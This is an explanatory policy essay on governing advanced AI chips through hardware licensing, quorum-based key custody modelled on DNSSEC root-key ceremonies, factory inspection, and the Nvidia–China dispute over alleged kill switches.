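A measure can observe what happens to a chip, report it to someone else, or limit what people can do with it. Most recent effort has gone into observing and reporting.

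| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU training threshold | In force | Reports, using developers' own figures |
| Nvidia's site checks | In use | Observe whether chips are still where they should be |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and to become compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | Observes chips and reports to Nvidia's service and, through audits, to BIS |
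| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill, but not yet law | Observes, and may also require reports |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Restrains exporters and operators by law |
| Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | Would restrain the chip itself |

Export controls also restrain, but they act on people. Commerce can refuse a licence before a sale, or punish a company afterwards.

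Reports can also restrain operators. If Fleet Intelligence shows that 500 chips have disappeared from a data centre, Nvidia can refuse to sell the operator any more, and prosecutors can investigate. That is a serious threat to a company that expects to keep buying chips, but much less of one to a shell company set up for a single shipment. The missing chips may also already be training a model in China by the time anyone notices.

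According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online. This is the only measure in the table that would make the chip enforce a permission. A smuggled chip could become useless once its licence lapsed, even if nobody knew where it was.

Hardware-enforced licensing is the furthest from use. Foster has announced a plan but no finished bill, and Ansari says the technology still needs research and development. If it takes as long as on-chip counting is estimated to take, and chip makers start at the end of 2027, licensed chips would become widespread between mid-2033 and the end of 2035. The license check would not affect chips that smugglers already have unless the chips' owners chose to install it.

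## Who should hold the root keys?

If a chip can't run without a licence, whoever signs the licences has a great deal of power. Foster's planned bill would create that role for every advanced processor, and whoever held it could decide which data centres work. The licensing key is only one of several secrets that hardware controls depend on, but people often treat them as one when they discuss "the root".

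### Four keys and a list

| Root | Who holds it today | What its holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Each chip has its own private key, and the chip maker signs the certificates | Impersonate one chip; with the maker's certificate-signing key, vouch for chips that don't exist |
| Firmware-signing key | The chip maker | Sign firmware that skips a licence check, reports false measurements or stops the chip |
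| Licensing key | Nobody yet, since hardware licences are still at the research stage | License any chip, or stop one by not renewing its licence |
| Rule-update key | Nobody yet, since flexHEG does not exist as a complete product | Change what every flexHEG chip permits |
| Verifier's list of accepted software | Nvidia for its own firmware and drivers; whoever runs the verifier for the rest | Pass off altered software as genuine, or make honest machines fail |

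Private companies control the roots of trust already in use. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares those in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google and Microsoft also run the machines that contain their roots, so each is in effect vouching for its own systems.

The firmware-signing key is the most powerful of the five, because firmware carries out the other checks. Suppose five countries share the licensing key and three of them must approve each licence, but the chip maker alone signs firmware. A single update that disabled the licence check would let the chips run without the countries' approval. To prevent this, chips could require the countries' signatures on any update to the code that checks licences.

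### Giving the licensing key to one holder

The chip maker is the simplest choice. Owners already have to trust its firmware, so a different key holder would add a second party that could fail or cheat. The chip maker also has the engineers to run signing servers and fix faults. However, it would have to cut off its own customers, and its home government could order it to sign or refuse.

A national regulator has a better claim to decide who may use compute, because courts and legislatures can overrule it. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which each chip needs a licence from the government of the country where it is meant to be used. They warn that this would give the government much more power over individual users. Licensing also wouldn't stop smuggling into a country whose government welcomed the chips.

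The exporting country could hold the key instead, but it would then have power over data centres in other countries. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). If the US Commerce Department signed the licences for American chips in Johor, it could stop a Chinese company's work there without Malaysia's consent.

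An owner that holds its own licensing key is safe from outside shutdown. It can still use licences to restrain its staff, tenants and AI agents, or to make its chips useless to a thief. But it can also license itself to do anything, so this arrangement gives a regulator no control. Owner control is more suitable when the hardware only produces receipts as evidence. Aarne and Petrie note that the owner then knows what each receipt would reveal and can refuse an illegal demand for one.

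An international body would answer to no single country, and it could inspect factories and keep the register of chips. Aarne and Petrie think governments would eventually need a body or forum like this if they relied on flexHEG for agreements with each other. It would still need offices in some country, and its members might take months to agree while AI kept changing. It also couldn't force a state with its own chip industry to keep building the check into new chips.

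### Sharing the decision among five holders

A quorum lets several of these candidates hold keys at once. Suppose five organisations have one key each, and chips accept a licence only if at least three of them have signed it. If attackers have a 5% chance of gaining control of each key, independently of the others, the chance that they control three or more is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

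The three terms cover the cases where exactly three, exactly four, or all five keys are stolen. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five.

Holders can also be unavailable because of a broken server, a strike or a political dispute. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, again independently of the others, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Signatures required | Chance that attackers can sign | Chance that too few holders can sign |
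|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A false signature and a missing one often do different amounts of harm, and three of five is a good compromise only if the harms are equal. A false rule update could remove the limits on every chip at once, so Aarne and Petrie would require all the major states or blocs to sign changes to the rules. With licences, they worry more about a government that refuses to sign for political reasons. They suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so an operator would be shut down only if all of them refused. This protects owners well but weakens enforcement, since a smuggler would need a signature from only one careless or friendly state.

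Under majority rule with one vote each, three states could approve a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by a fourth. Powerful states would probably demand a veto to prevent this. But if every change needs every state's consent, the state least worried about AI decides how fast the rules change. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one signature as a bloc, which would give them a say without adding dozens of vetoes.

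All the figures in the table depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five keys at once, such as a flaw in a signing device that every holder bought. The chance of a breach then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% under the three-of-five rule, and from 0.00003% to about 1% under the five-of-five rule. Adding a sixth or seventh holder with the same device would not bring either figure below 1%. Holders can also fail together if they are allied governments that sign whatever their strongest member wants, or organisations in one country that all receive the same court order.

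### How the internet shares a root key

The internet's domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. The holder of each level's key vouches for the key below it, in a chain that starts from one root key. The DNS root has been signed this way since 2010.

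ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the root key in hardware security modules. These are devices that store keys, stay off the network, and can destroy the keys if someone tampers with them. ICANN's staff use the root key at formal ceremonies, which IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* puts at about four a year. (IANA is the name for ICANN's work of keeping the internet's central registries.)

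IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to supply credentials before a module will work. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, which works with ICANN on the root. The policy also gives every smartcard the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from locked boxes and witnesses.

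One of these officers describes the ceremony in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The officers bring the physical keys to the boxes, check seals and serial numbers, and watch ICANN's staff follow a script, while ICANN streams the event live. They can refuse to take part, but they can't sign anything themselves. In 2008, the US government considered a plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, that would have shared control more fully by giving each of several organisations a fragment of the root key.

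The arrangement has a good record. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception. However, a failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days.

A licensing body could copy the way DNSSEC divides the work between two levels of key. At a typical ceremony, the root key signs the working keys for the next three months, and these sign the ordinary records. A licensing body could likewise keep its root key offline and use it each quarter to authorise a working key, which would sign the weekly chip licences. Signing those licences at root key ceremonies would be far too slow, since ICANN may need 30 days' notice to arrange one. A thief who copied the working key could sign valid licences for three months at most.

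DNSSEC also shows how separate holders can fail together. In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), Wessels and Arends recall that the pandemic forced officers to attend remotely until 2022. In 2023, ICANN generated a new root key but had to retire it because the manufacturer's support for the modules was ending. The officers were independent of each other, but they all needed to travel and relied on the same model of device.

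The two ceremony sites for the DNSSEC root key also depend on the same country, since both are in the United States. The US Commerce Department's formal role in managing the root ended on 1 October 2016, according to BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test*, but an officer writing for APNIC worries that the government could keep foreign officers out. The officer suggests opening sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

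### When a key is lost, stolen or replaced

Losing a licensing key could do more immediate damage than having it stolen. A thief can license only chips that they or their customers can reach, and all other chips keep working. But if the only copy of the key were destroyed on day 3 of a seven-day licence, the operator's 10,000 chips would all stop at the end of day 7. Every other chip that needed a licence from the same key would also stop when its current licence ran out.

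Backups prevent this, but each one is another thing to steal. ICANN encrypts its backups with a further key, which it splits into seven shares held by outsiders. Any five shares can rebuild that key. If three were lost, it would be impossible to rebuild the key from them, so IANA's policy requires each holder to prove once a year that they still have their share. Under the same policy, if ICANN loses track of a single backup device while distributing a new root key, it must treat the root key as compromised and never use it.

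A licensing body could also sign licences in advance. ICANN normally can't issue signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but an April 2020 change to the policy allows it to prepare later ones in an emergency and lock them away. Stored licences could keep honest operators running through a long outage, but an operator that stole the ones stored for it could keep running after the licensing body decided to cut it off.

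Replacing a root key takes years, because every device that relies on the old one has to receive the new one. ICANN planned its first replacement for October 2017 but, according to Wessels and Arends, delayed it a year because some of the computers that check DNS signatures seemed not to have the new key. For the second replacement, ICANN published the new key in January 2025 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went as planned but affected some systems (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027.

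AI chips would need a similar overlap between the old and new keys. A chip stored in a warehouse could still miss the change, and would then reject every licence signed with the new key. The rule-update holders could fix this by signing firmware that installed a replacement licensing key, which would also help if the old key were stolen. But that power would give them the final say over licences, so dividing the two roles would protect less than it appeared to.

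### Checking the hardware beneath the keys

A quorum of key holders is useless if the chip doesn't check their signatures. Aarne and Petrie distrust the use of commercial security designs in agreements between rival states. Manufacturers design them to resist weaker attackers than states and rush them to market, and buyers can rarely judge how secure they are.

Open designs would let each government's engineers look for flaws themselves. OpenTitan is an open design for a hardware root of trust, and Caliptra is one meant for data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a flexHEG design might use them directly. They note that such projects have limited resources, but that governments or philanthropists could easily provide more.

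Reviewers can miss a deliberate weakness even in an open design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that engineers from rival countries justify every design choice to each other, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. This should work better for the processor's logic than for its enclosure, which engineers can't verify mathematically.

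If rivals can't agree on a design, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both, and would lock if their outputs differed. Nobody could use a back door in one processor to approve forbidden work unless the other had a matching flaw. Aarne and Petrie think it would be affordable to double spending on protection from perhaps 5% to 10% of the device's cost.

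However, either bloc could sabotage the device by making its own processor disagree. Both processors must agree (a two-of-two quorum), so if each were unavailable 5% of the time, the device would stall almost 10% of the time. Both blocs would also have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs, as well as its enclosure.

Even if the design is good, someone also has to check that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie's plan for production includes cameras and resident inspectors from each bloc, tests by someone other than the manufacturer, and random assignment of finished chips to customers. Random assignment would prevent an attacker who corrupted one batch from arranging to buy it.

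Inspectors would also pick about 1 in 1,000 finished devices for closer study. They would feed each one unusual inputs, try to trigger its self-disabling mechanism, and take detailed images of some chips to compare with the design. If a factory had secretly added 1,000 bad devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, but with 10 bad devices it would be only 1%. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 10, inspectors would need to study about a quarter of all production.

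Sampling, like inspecting chips in use, works better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough for such a theft. Even if the sample includes a bad device, it helps only if the tests and images reveal what is wrong with that device.

An image of a chip cannot show whether someone kept a copy of its private key. Nvidia says that it destroys the other copies during manufacture, but a buyer cannot confirm this by examining the chip. If the chip generated its own private key, the factory would never have a copy, but someone would still have to certify the matching public key and could certify a false one.

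### China, Nvidia and the fear of a back door

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sells in China. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator demanded explanations and supporting evidence under China's data and network security laws. It also referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

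The regulator based its case on unnamed American AI experts. According to its statement, reported in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, these experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The claim was partly right about tracking, since Nvidia demonstrated a location check later that year. It was much less convincing about shutdown, at least for a switch that could resist an owner's attacks. As late as April 2026, Ansari found no working prototype of a hardware licence or off-switch. A crude secret switch would be easier to build, but neither government has published evidence of one in the H20.

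Nvidia denied having any back doors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published a post in English and Chinese a week later. In that post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

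Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the government's access also made people distrust the system.

Much of Nvidia's post is about controls that are secret or work without the owner's knowledge and consent. Those objections would not apply to a compute licence that was public, with an open design and a quorum. The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because the key for a public licensing scheme would be as attractive to a thief as the key for a secret one, and its loss would stop as many chips.

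Nvidia already has some power over chips it has sold, because it signs their firmware and can revoke their certificates. But an owner can decline a firmware update, and a GPU with a revoked certificate fails attestation yet keeps working. With a licensing key, the chip would stop working by itself. The post also praised optional software that customers control, although Nvidia has since made its own monitoring software compulsory for some foreign data centres.

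China's worry would be much more justified if the United States adopted hardware licences. American chip makers have approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times. If chips like these needed a new American licence every week, Washington could stop any of them within a week by not renewing its licence. Foster's plan might create this power, depending on who signed the licences, but the Chip Security Act would not.

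For this reason, FlexHEG's supporters want several countries to share control. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, proposed that countries set the rules jointly and that firmware require several signatures. It also suggested that chips which enforced their own rules might make central registers, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary. But Aarne and Petrie think early enclosures will not be secure enough to leave unsupervised, so countries would need registers and inspections as well. A country that accepted flexHEG to avoid foreign inspectors would probably still have to admit them.

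### The power to withhold compute

DNSSEC is a less reassuring precedent for the risk that a key holder abuses its power. Its root key may only be used to sign the keys for the whole root zone, so ICANN's staff can't use a key-signing ceremony to cut off one company. Computer operators can also turn off DNSSEC checking if they stop trusting the root. A licensing body would sign for individual chips, and a chip's owner could not turn off the check. The body could therefore punish a critic or favour a company's rival, and a company that depended on AI might have only days to get help from a court.

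A shared key makes this harder but creates another danger. A state that secretly learned how to bypass the rules on its own chips could veto every update that might repair the flaw, leaving it the only state free of the rules. If the rules were about to expire, it could also refuse to renew them and leave its rivals' chips locked. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent the lockout but not repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie concede that this risk could make binding rules unacceptable to major states.

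They use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement on AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *V*, and losing is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, which is also worth nothing. If the first side to cheat would otherwise win with probability *w*, neither side gains by cheating as long as:

*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

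With *V* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *w* is below about 74%. If the chips only produce evidence, a side that quickly discovers the other's cheating can abandon the limits at once, so *w* might be close to 50% and the left-hand side about 0.68. Under binding rules, a side that had secretly unlocked its own chips would face a rival whose chips were still locked. If that raised *w* to 90%, the left-hand side would be about 1.2 and a side would gain by cheating.

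The model weakens the assumption that a root that can stop chips is always safer than one that can only report on them, though real governments don't think in these terms and different values would give different answers. Aarne and Petrie describe one case where binding rules would be better: if a few hours of cheating could bring decisive victory. They did not find that plausible in 2025. Binding rules might also keep an agreement from collapsing overnight, because countries would need time to build or free enough chips to race.

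For those who still want chips that can refuse work, Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to limit the key holders' discretion:

- A chip could work whenever it was close enough to an approved landmark server. The server's owner could then control where chips ran, but not single out one user's chips.
- The controls could apply only to specialised AI chips, never to phones or personal computers.
- Chips could always permit a basic amount of computing. A small cluster with a slow network connection could run anything, and nobody could withdraw approval from certain programs already judged safe.

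They compare the basic allowance to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. The allowance would also do little for a business that needs 10,000 chips. A better protection for that business would be a rule that its licence could lapse only if several independent states refused to renew it.

Aarne and Petrie's broader defence is that governments will control AI anyway if they come to think it is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that flexHEG could make this control more private and more widely shared. This is a fair argument for choosing flexHEG over inspectors who read a company's code, but a weaker one for giving anyone a licensing key. Export controls and inspections need many officials, who can object, delay or leak, while withholding a signature might take only one person, or no one if the signing server is switched off.
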